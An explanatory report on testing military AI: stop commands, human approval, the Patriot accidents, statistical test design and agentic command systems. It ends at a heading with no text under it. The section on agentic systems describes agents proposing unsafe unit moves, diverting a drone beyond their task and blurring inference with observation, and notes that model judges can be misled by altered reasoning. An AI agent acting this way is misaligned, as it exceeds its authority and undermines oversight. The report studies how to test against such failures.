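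MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new department guidance that turns two other principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into contract terms for buying language models. Suppliers must answer a written notice of an apparent violation within 15 business days, and the department can act against those that fail to correct a problem. These terms make the principles enforceable, but a supplier can meet the deadline without showing how often its model is wrong. "Bias" here also means political slant, so a model could satisfy the terms and still mislabel pickups.

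Compliance can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise, largely because the people involved assumed an aircraft with a long record must be safe.

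Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, while the department had 378 AI uses, or 126 for each person in the division. The division does not have to review every system, because the military services and agencies do most of the work themselves, but with so few staff it can't check many of their documents.

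GAO also surveyed officials on ten projects, most of which had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. According to KJZZ, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding. These results cannot be generalized to the whole department because GAO selected the projects and some were at an early stage.

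The best protection against empty paperwork is to pair each document with a check that could show it is wrong, such as the hash or the sample of training clips. These checks can be quick. Comparing 200 clips with a data card, at a minute each, takes three hours and 20 minutes.

Others object that developers grade themselves. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Testing and Evaluation* page offers teams "essential self-assessment questions", and under the AI Act most makers will assess their own systems. Self-assessment can mislead even when everyone is honest, because the best of several scores is partly luck, as with the best tools in the Air Force's planning experiment. If developers train 20 versions of the aid, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best scorer on the same 200 clips will get about 85% right on average. In practice the versions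 would fail on many of the same clips, so the best score would be less inflated.

The department's manual addresses this with two sets of test data. Developers and testers share one, so that both can measure the model in the same way, and the testers withhold the other. The withheld set must include new kinds of example and allow for faulty inputs. It protects against self-grading only if somebody independent runs the test.

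That independence has weakened somewhat. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation also publishes the guidance on developmental testing. The January strategy made the under secretary responsible for setting up the board that can waive requirements. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is separate and holds a statutory post, but the Secretary of Defense ordered that office reorganised after a review identified functions as redundant and not required by law (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Contractors or programme teams develop systems like the video aid, so having one official above both them and the testers isn't quite the same as developers testing their own work, though that official may still want the system fielded quickly.

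Finally, the policy may change after a system is tested but before it is used. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the guidebook to 27 February 2025, and the budget office replaced one of the seven policies the guidebook lists about five weeks later. NSPM-11 orders agencies to review their AI guidance every year. An aid that takes two years to develop could easily be subject to different rules at the end than at the start.

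Testers can limit the damage by storing measurements apart from verdicts. If a new policy lowers the ceiling for false "military" labels from 20% to 10%, anyone with the counts for each group can see that cars over woodland now fail as well, without flying another drone. A new test is necessary only if the new policy covers something that nobody measured, such as errors at night.

Each verdict should include the policy version it is based on and any waivers. If the Barrier Removal Board excused the aid from the bias test, the record should read "waived", not "passed", because the analyst would still be using an aid whose error rate on pickups nobody had measured.

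## Testing whether people can intervene and stop the system

Governability is the ability of the people responsible for a system to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. Testers can check it fairly directly by making the system misbehave and recording whether anyone stops it. A stop button prevents harm only if four steps succeed.

- Notice: somebody sees that the system is behaving oddly.
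- Judge: that person correctly decides that it needs stopping.
- Act in time: the person gives the command before the harm is done.
- Obey: the system carries out the command.

If stopping a fault takes four steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, people will stop only about 66% of faults. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car had a working brake pedal, but the operator was looking at her phone, so the first step failed.

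### What the American directive requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it, while a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to the video aid on an unarmed drone. If a programme built the aid into an armed drone to point out targets, the combination would be a semi-autonomous weapon.

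Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Somebody has demonstrated that the system, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits and control | The weapon will finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Trained operators can understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
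| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and a monitoring regime covers changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, have assessed performance |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The fielding requirements use the word "demonstrated", which gives testers grounds to ask for more than a written procedure. But the directive does not specify how often operators must succeed.

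The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that "human judgment" means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon may then operate autonomously, without a person approving each shot. Only one category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, must by definition let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition therefore sets a time limit but doesn't specify its length.

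Many weapons do not need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised weapons that target objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. It cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, though the department may have reviewed some since.

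The 2023 text of the directive may soon be replaced. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by October. In July, Just Security pointed out that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, and suggested using the update to tighten the definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require tests of whether the AI is robust and whether developers can quickly reprogramme it, but it leaves others to set the number of trials and the pass marks.

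### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

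Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers in some detail whether people can notice a problem and judge what to do, and whether the system responds when they intervene. It addresses timing only implicitly, through the word "effectively", and specifies no success rate. The law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties seems to have left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. The second person adds very little if the same poor photograph misleads both.

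### Designing the test

A governability test needs faults that the user doesn't expect. For the video aid, it could run as follows.

1. Testers collect realistic faults, mostly wrong labels from the aid's past failures, and add a few of other kinds, such as a frozen picture that still carries fresh labels.
2. Software inserts the faults into simulated flights at random moments. Neither the analyst nor the observers in the room know when.
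3. Each analyst flies some missions with a normal workload and others with a high one, for example one drone and then three.
4. The log records when the fault began, when the analyst gave a command and when the system stopped.
5. After each mission, the analyst watches a replay and says which faults they noticed but let pass. This helps to separate failures to notice from failures of judgement.
6. In separate drills, testers send the stop command when the link is poor, the processor is busy or other commands are waiting.

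Testers should keep timing each response even after it is too late to prevent the harm. If they discard late responses, they will overestimate how fast people are and will not know what a longer delay would achieve. They should also count the times an analyst stops a system that is working properly, just as they count false alarms in the prediction test.

Testers should run separate drills for the obey step because a stop command that works on the bench can fail in the field. They need to know whether "stop" cancels orders already sent to the drone. They also need to know what the drone does next, since some aircraft can safely hover but others can't hover at all.

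They also need to know who can stop the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that the president ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now make sure that no outside party can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This protects a unit from losing a tool during an operation. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault may need approval before switching the system off, so the unit's own ability to stop it matters more.

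### How often the analyst succeeds

Suppose the aid's label takes effect ten seconds after it appears unless the analyst cancels it. In the test, analysts notice 60% of planted errors. Their response times follow a common pattern: most people respond fairly quickly and a few take very long. The times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 7 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5.

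The share of responses that arrive within ten seconds is Φ(ln(10/7)/0.5) = Φ(0.71), or about 76%, where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. If analysts judge every noticed error correctly and the system always carries out their commands, they stop 0.60 × 0.76, or about 46%, of the wrong labels. The other 54% or so take effect even though a person is nominally in control every time.

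With invented figures for other conditions, the results might be:

| Condition | Noticed | In time, if noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 60% | 76% | 46% |
| High workload, median response 10 seconds | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Normal workload, label waits 20 seconds | 60% | 98% | 59% |
| Normal workload, clearer warning | 90% | 76% | 69% |

Doubling the delay adds 13 points, but no delay can raise the figure above 60%, because analysts never react to the errors they miss. A clearer warning helps more, if it appears for most errors but not for many correct labels. If analysts judged only 90% of the noticed errors correctly and 98% of commands got through, the 46% would fall to about 40%.

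If 25 analysts each face four faults and stop 46 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faults stopped is about 37% to 56%, and wider if some analysts are much better than others. That is precise enough to reject a claim that analysts stop nearly everything, but not to compare two similar screens.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Road research has the largest body of evidence on how long people need to resume control. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it signals the driver to take over, and researchers time the response. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the signal used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a take-over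 in the experiment. They responded more slowly when they had been holding a phone or tablet or looking at another task.

Designers should allow more time than people take on average. If take-over times had a mean of 2.7 seconds and the same log-normal spread as the analysts' responses, about 40% of drivers would take over too late in a car that allowed 2.7 seconds. The car would have to allow about 7.6 seconds to give 99% of drivers enough time.

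Urgency also makes the average hard to interpret, because drivers partly adapt to the time they have. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Even after drivers resume control, they may need more time to drive well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle.

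Most of these figures also overstate how well people can intervene, because the car announces that it needs help and the driver doesn't have to discover the fault. Uber's alarm came too late for almost anyone to use, and the video aid gives no alarm when it is wrong. The times are therefore a guide only to the third step, in a task that most adults have practised for years.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

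The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft.

In March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the system had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On the battery crew's screen, it appeared to be coming straight at them. They queried it electronically for a friendly identification code and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

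The crew could have kept the system from firing, but they had no good reason to doubt the display. The board found that the classification criteria were too broad, that training had concentrated on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms, and that the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. It thought the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but waiting would have seemed reckless to people who expected a missile to hit them.

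On 2 April, another Patriot misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for an engagement. The people giving the command did not understand that it would let the system fire, because the system was in automatic mode.

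The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that crews worked under a largely automatic protocol and had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot units. This created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. Automatic operation was still useful because a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles may have less than a minute to deal with each one. The present directive probably exempts the Patriot from senior review because it defends against such attacks.

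### Whether required approval ensures control

Many proposals for keeping people in control require a human to approve each action. With the video aid, a label would then take effect only after the analyst accepted it, so slow responses would no longer let errors through. The share of errors stopped would rise from 46% to 60%. The other 40% would still take effect, and each would be recorded as approved by a human.

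The case for approval as a guarantee depends on four premises, and each can fail.

A person who can reject a system's proposals may not really be deciding each case. In military and civilian experiments on automation bias, people have followed advice that they could have rejected. Complacency makes this worse when nearly every proposal is correct.

The second is that the person knows something the machine does not. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case without any AI. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of American Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He had the authority, the experience and a real choice, but all his information supported firing. Three reports that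 are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong in one case out of 1,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case out of ten if they all inherit the same mistake. An AI system that merges several sensors into one recommendation can hide from the person approving it whether the sensors' errors are independent.

Third, the person needs enough time and freedom to refuse. The Tornado case shows that having the authority to refuse helps little when the decision has to be made in a minute and refusal seems likely to be fatal. A junior officer who must explain every rejection but no approvals is also under pressure to approve.

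The last premise is that refusal prevents the action. It usually does if the system cannot act without approval, but operators have to know which command counts as approval, and in the F/A-18 case they apparently did not.

Approval is still useful because it keeps the system from acting when the analyst is distracted or the link fails, and it identifies somebody who must answer for the decision. Ramos still wants a human to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions between his sources, but he argues that it cannot judge intent among civilians and disguised enemies.

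*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving every action is the wrong goal. It says the popular idea of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It proposes that a commander set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, as officers do for human subordinates, and then let the machine act. It also notes that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

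This approach suits fast defensive weapons better than individual approval does, but the commander has to make the decisive judgement earlier, with less information. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station in July 2026. Human operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and its software then selected the target, believed to be propane tanks. If a force relies on limits set beforehand, testers have to check whether the machine stays within them and whether anyone can call it back when the situation changes.

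Testers can measure what human approval contributes by running the same simulated missions in three ways: with approval required, with only a human veto, and with no human decision. If wrong strikes are about as common with approval as with no human decision, the approval step provides very little control, even though it produces records.

### The 2026 dispute over targeting speed

The war in Iran made the argument urgent. Central Command reportedly used Claude to generate about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing them all in that time without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many they rejected, so we cannot conclude from the total alone that the review was a formality.

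The change in written doctrine is better documented. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, whose journalists read the revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the chapter does not supply them. The chapter describes what may come, so it is not evidence that AI was choosing targets in Iran.

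A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both claims could be true, because an officer can approve every target and still have too little time or information to catch the wrong ones.

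The gravest allegation concerns a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. It has not been publicly established whether AI helped choose the target, and the Bloomberg report does not attribute the strike to AI. Even if AI did propose the target, investigators would have to find out whether the people who approved it had any sign that a school was there.

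Congress may require by law that humans keep authority over lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision for this to the annual defence bill. To find out whether the people given that authority can catch bad targets at the pace of a real campaign, the Pentagon would still have to plant some in an exercise run at that pace and count how many they miss.

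## Combining the measurements in one test programme

No unit will lend its analysts for a separate trial of each quality described so far, so testers have to fit as many measurements as they can into each session. They also have to take each measurement early enough to affect a decision. The programme for the video aid might have six stages.

| Stage | Main measurements | Who takes part | Decision |
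|---|---|---|---|
| Mock-up | Function allocation, workload, usability | 6 to 8 analysts | How to divide the work and how many analysts to assign |
| Trained model | Accuracy and bias by terrain, model and data cards | Nobody | Whether to retrain the model or narrow its use |
| Simulator | Reliance, prediction test, situation awareness, trust | 12 to 24 analysts | Whether to change the screen or the training |
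| Complete system | Emergent behaviour, including free play; stop commands | 3 or 4 crews | Whether an operational test would be safe |
| Operational test | Analyst alone, aid alone and both together; handovers; whether analysts stop faults | 24 new analysts | Whether to field the aid, and with what limits |
| Service | Planted errors, monthly checks of labels, unaided skill | Every analyst in the unit | Whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw the aid |

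The mock-up needs no model. A tester in another room supplies the labels, one in five of them wrong, and the analyst works as if the aid existed. Errors are cheapest to fix at this stage, which is why CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of defence testing, recommends placing operators with developers early.

Testers can also use the early stages to try out their measures. After supporting several programmes, the CDAO warned that a team's first metrics will not be the right ones, and that its first division of data between training and testing will almost certainly be wrong. It advises teams to save data for later. If the simulator trials reveal a problem with pickups under trees, the testers will need clips of such pickups that the model has not seen, and will have none if the developers have already used them all for training.

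The operational test needs new analysts because those who flew in the simulator have already learned the aid's weaknesses. In its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense requires operational testers to assess how well users can predict a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. The programme should therefore repeat the prediction test during the operational test.

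### Which measurements can share a session

Two measurements can share a session if neither changes the behaviour the other records. Software can log decisions and response times in every mission without disturbing anyone. A workload questionnaire and the three-item trust scale take a minute or two after each block of clips. Other measurements interfere with each other, mostly because they reveal what the testers are looking for.

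| Measurement | What it can spoil | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the simulator to ask questions | Attention during long quiet periods, and time taken to stop a fault | Use separate missions |
| Asking analysts to predict the aid's errors | Reliance, because analysts start looking for errors | Do it after the reliance missions |
| Planting many faults | Trust and reliance in later missions | Keep to a realistic rate, or do it later |
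| Having analysts answer before they see the label | Workload and speed, if the label normally appears at once | Use a separate block |
| Telling analysts which answers were right | The prediction test | Wait until the end |

Each analyst could therefore fly ordinary missions on the first day. On the second, they could fly missions with faults, then missions with freezes, and then take the prediction test. The replay and interview would come last. The one remaining conflict is that analysts who notice the faults learn where the aid fails and may then do better on the prediction test. With 24 analysts, the testers could give half of them the prediction test straight after training and compare the two halves.

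### Choosing conditions and their order

The aid's results may depend on terrain, workload, link quality and the analyst's experience. Terrain can change from one clip to the next, but workload and link quality have to stay the same for a while to have a realistic effect. Each analyst could work through four blocks of ten clips: one drone with a good link (A), one drone with a poor link (B), three drones with a good link (C) and three drones with a poor link (D). Half the clips in each block show woodland. Testers then weight the results to match the usual mix of conditions.

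With 12 analysts, this gives 240 answers with a good link and 240 with a poor one. The same 480 answers also give 240 for each workload and 240 for each terrain, so testers don't need a separate trial for each condition. They can also see how conditions combine, such as when a poor link does no harm with one drone but a lot with three. Each combination of terrain, workload and link has only 60 answers, so testers will detect only large effects of this kind.

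Analysts get better with practice and worse with fatigue. If everyone flew the blocks in the order A, B, C, D, testers could not separate the effect of three drones from that of fatigue. Using four orders largely solves this: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across the four, each block appears once in every position and follows every other block exactly once. Three analysts fly each order.

Balancing the order of conditions does not help when a condition has a lasting effect. An analyst who has seen explanations of the aid's labels for an hour cannot forget them before the next block, so to test explanations, the programme needs one group that sees them and another that doesn't.

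### Why 480 answers are worth about 98

Twelve analysts who label 40 clips each give 480 answers, but answers from the same analyst tend to resemble each other because careful analysts get more clips right than hurried ones. If analysts are right 80% of the time on average, even a correlation of 0.1 between any two answers by the same analyst means that their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

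The correction is the one used earlier for repeated runs by the same crew. Statisticians call the divisor the design effect:

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9

The 480 answers therefore provide as much information about the average analyst as about 98 independent answers would (480 / 4.9). The 95% confidence interval around 80% is about 8 points either way, but a tester who ignored the correlation would report less than 4.

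| Analysts | Clips each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 98 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 108 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 166 |
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 196 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 253 |

Doubling the number of clips adds the equivalent of only ten independent answers, while doubling the number of analysts adds 98. Twelve analysts cannot provide the equivalent of more than 12 / 0.1 = 120 independent answers, however many clips they label. Testers should therefore recruit more analysts, even if each has time for fewer clips. The main cost is training, since an analyst who labels ten clips needs the same course as one who labels 80.

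Clips cause a similar problem. If all the analysts see the same 40, their answers to a given clip will also be correlated, because a lorry under dense trees is hard for everyone. If that correlation is 0.2, the 480 answers give only about as much information as 68 independent ones. Testers can avoid this loss by drawing a different set of clips for each analyst from a large pool.

The correlation matters much less when testers compare conditions, as long as every analyst works in both. Suppose testers want to know how much a poor link lowers accuracy. If six analysts fly with a good link and six with a poor one, the confidence interval for the difference is about 16 points either way, because one group may contain more careful people. If all 12 fly with both, testers can compare each analyst's own results under the two links, and the interval shrinks to about 7 points either way. This assumes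 that the link affects all analysts about equally.

The same analyst cannot be both new and experienced, so a comparison of six new analysts with six experienced ones keeps the wider interval. Even with 12 in each group, the interval would be about 11 points either way. A programme that needs to measure the effect of experience should plan for more people from the start.

### Choosing the analysts

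Collecting more answers does not correct for unrepresentative participants. Suppose the best fifth of analysts are right 90% of the time with the aid and the rest 77.5%, which makes 80% overall. If a commander sends only analysts from the best fifth, testers will measure about 90%, and extra clips will make that figure look more precise without bringing it closer to 80%. Analysts selected this way also differ less from one another than analysts in general do, so testers will underestimate the correlation between answers from the same analyst and report an interval that is too narrow.

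Engineers know the aid's weaknesses, so they would catch errors that a new analyst would accept. But they may also be worse at recognising vehicles, so even the direction of the bias is hard to predict. They are still useful in the early stages, when the aim is to find faults rather than estimate how often they happen.

Operators who work with the developers, as CNAS recommends, slowly become insiders too. They can advise on the operational test, but their scores should not count towards its result.

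Drawing analysts at random from the unit's roster is fairer than letting a commander choose them. A commander may send the best analysts to make a good impression, or the ones the unit can most easily spare. Testers should draw separately from new and experienced analysts, include those who work nights, and record who was unavailable and why.

### What to retest after an update

Developers will update the aid long after the operational test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that a model retrained under operational conditions needs regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to automate this testing as far as possible. It also requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger a new test after fielding, and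 requires testers to support ways of going back to an earlier version.

For the video aid, the rules might be:

| What changed | Rerun without people | Repeat with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code only, with the same errors on the same clips | Stored clips, timing, stop commands | Nothing |
| Where the aid makes errors | The same, plus bias by vehicle type and terrain | Prediction test and reliance, after a notice to analysts |
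| Screen, label wording or speed | Timing and stop commands | Workload, reliance and noticing faults |
| Tasks, authority or type of user | Everything | Full operational test |

Overall accuracy is a poor trigger. The update that made the aid better over woodland but worse over open ground cut its overall error rate from 20% to about 18%. Suppose analysts catch 60% of the errors over woodland, where they check carefully, and 10% over open ground. If they never reject a correct label, the share of clips that end with a wrong label is:

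| | Woodland | Open ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1/3 × 40% × 0.4 = 5.3% | 2/3 × 10% × 0.9 = 6.0% | 11.3% |
| New version | 1/3 × 25% × 0.4 = 3.3% | 2/3 × 15% × 0.9 = 9.0% | 12.3% |

The model has improved, but the analyst misses more wrong labels because the errors now occur in labels that nobody checks. Testers can make this estimate overnight from stored clips and old logs. It is valid only if analysts keep checking as they did before, so it cannot replace a new trial, but it can show that the programme needs one before releasing the update.

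Stored clips also become less useful as a test over time. Developers who learn whether each update passed will gradually adapt the model to the withheld clips, even though they never see them. The Department of Defense's manual says that the independent test set may grow over time to become more comprehensive. Adding recent footage each month, with verified labels, would keep the test useful for longer and keep the clips similar to what the analysts now see.

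### Systems whose tasks nobody can list

All this assumes that testers can say what the system does. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence testers can have in agents that help to direct military forces. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

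Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and also interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that established methods make eight assumptions:

- Testers can describe the system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other systems in advance.
- Repeated trials are comparable, results stay valid until somebody declares a change, and the goal stays fixed.
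- Parts that work separately will behave predictably together.
- A person can supervise the system.

Agents weaken all of these measurements. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving away the unit that protects it. A tester who sorts the agent's actions by type would put both moves under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one.

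The retesting rules above fail in another scenario. An agent keeps a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture includes the agent's own inferences, which the agent does not distinguish from observations. The agent's behaviour changes as its memory grows, but nobody has updated the software, so nothing triggers a new test.

Testers have to judge how an agent reaches a result as well as the result itself. If an agentic version of the video aid is told to "find the convoy", it might do so by diverting a drone that was protecting a patrol. It would still pass a test that scored only whether it found the convoy.

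Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe or effective, but that they could support narrower ones as the methods mature. For the agentic aid, the claims might be:

- It searches for vehicles within a stated area and does nothing else.
- It reaches its answers by acceptable steps.
- Software blocks any command to a drone assigned to another unit, whatever the model proposes.
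- Its results vary between runs of the same scenario by no more than a stated amount.

The last claim requires repeated runs, which raises the same problem as repeated answers from one analyst. If the correlation between runs of a scenario is 0.3, ten runs of each of 50 scenarios give about as much information as 135 independent runs, while two runs of each of 250 scenarios give about as much as 385. Testers could run a few scenarios many times to measure the variation and then use the rest of their time on new ones.

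Richard and colleagues recommend using other language models to read these runs and decide what people should examine, but not to certify a system. They cite a benchmark in which no model judge did well on every type of task. In other research, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

When testers cannot get evidence before fielding, Richard and colleagues want someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty and each result to have an expiry condition. A commander might treat the aid's test results as valid for 60 days, or until the aid gains a new tool or a certain amount of memory, whichever comes first.

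The researchers ran no tests. They inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and the descriptions of methods, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. The researchers also leave human supervision largely unassessed, because operators can match their reliance only to performance that has been measured. Testers of the agentic aid should therefore first measure how much its performance varies, then show analysts several different runs of each scenario, including bad ones, because the result could otherwise depend on one lucky run.

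Testers of generative models must also decide how to combine results across tasks. On HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark cited by War on the Rocks, models of the time made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but an average across tasks would still hide which tasks a unit can trust them with. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) calls for more research on metrics, data and how to balance results on tasks with competing objectives. For example, a model that summarises reports in fewer words may leave out more of the doubts in them.

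### Whether this testing is too slow

Many people who want AI in service quickly think a programme like this adds to the delay. A model may be out of date before the testers finish, and until then the analysts work without it. The National Academies agree that treating requirements for AI like those for hardware is likely to cause unnecessary delays. They also point out that officials could discard an AI system for missing a narrow requirement even though it tested better than expected.

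War on the Rocks argues instead that the department's 30-day deadline for adopting new models defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out where it fails. The experiments on reliance suggest that operators could equally trust such a model too much, which would be worse. Testing also may not be the main cause of delay. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though its new board could already waive testing rules.

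The time worth spending on a test depends on how likely the aid is to do harm and how long it will stay in use. Suppose a unit labels 20,000 clips a month, and there is an 80% chance that the aid would raise analysts' accuracy by 11 percentage points and a 20% chance that it would lower it by 10. Fielding the aid at once adds an average of 1,360 correct labels a month (0.8 × 2,200 − 0.2 × 2,000), or 16,320 in a year. Running a one-month test that reveals which case is true, then fielding the aid only if it helps, adds an average of 1,760 a month (0.8 × 2,200) for the remaining 11 months, or 19,360.

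In this example, testing is worthwhile if it takes less than about 2.7 months. If a new model will replace the aid after six months, the limit falls to about 1.4 months, so advocates of speed have a reasonable objection to long tests of short-lived models. But if the errors in the bad case did five times as much harm, fielding the untested aid would do more harm than good on average. Any test that detected the bad case before the model was replaced would then be worthwhile. The figures assume that nobody would discover the problem in service, so good monitoring weakens the case for a long test beforehand.

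Several proposals would shorten the testing without dropping any of it. CNAS recommends common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own, and test safety rules that take into account that drones carry no crew. The National Academies describe how Project Maven saved time by searching for existing military requirements that its software could meet, instead of writing new ones. The CDAO has built shared software for testing models, starting with computer vision. The software deliberately covers only the model, so it speeds up the part of the test programme that already takes the least time.

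Tests with people will take longest, mainly because testers have to find and train participants. A standing panel could help. If 96 analysts each gave two days a year, testers could test four updates a year, with 48 analysts taking part for one day each per update. They would need to rotate the panel, since analysts who take part frequently become as unrepresentative as hand-picked crews.

The Department of Defense has reduced its independent oversight of testing. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office approves test plans and reports to Congress, while the armed services' own agencies run most of the tests. The cut therefore doesn't directly reduce the number of tests,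 and it may speed up approvals. But fewer people now check whether a plan tests a system with ordinary analysts or a hand-picked crew, and the services that want the systems are less likely than the office to raise the matter. Any harm would be hard to trace to the cut, because it would appear years later as faults that a better test might have found.

### What to measure first when time is short

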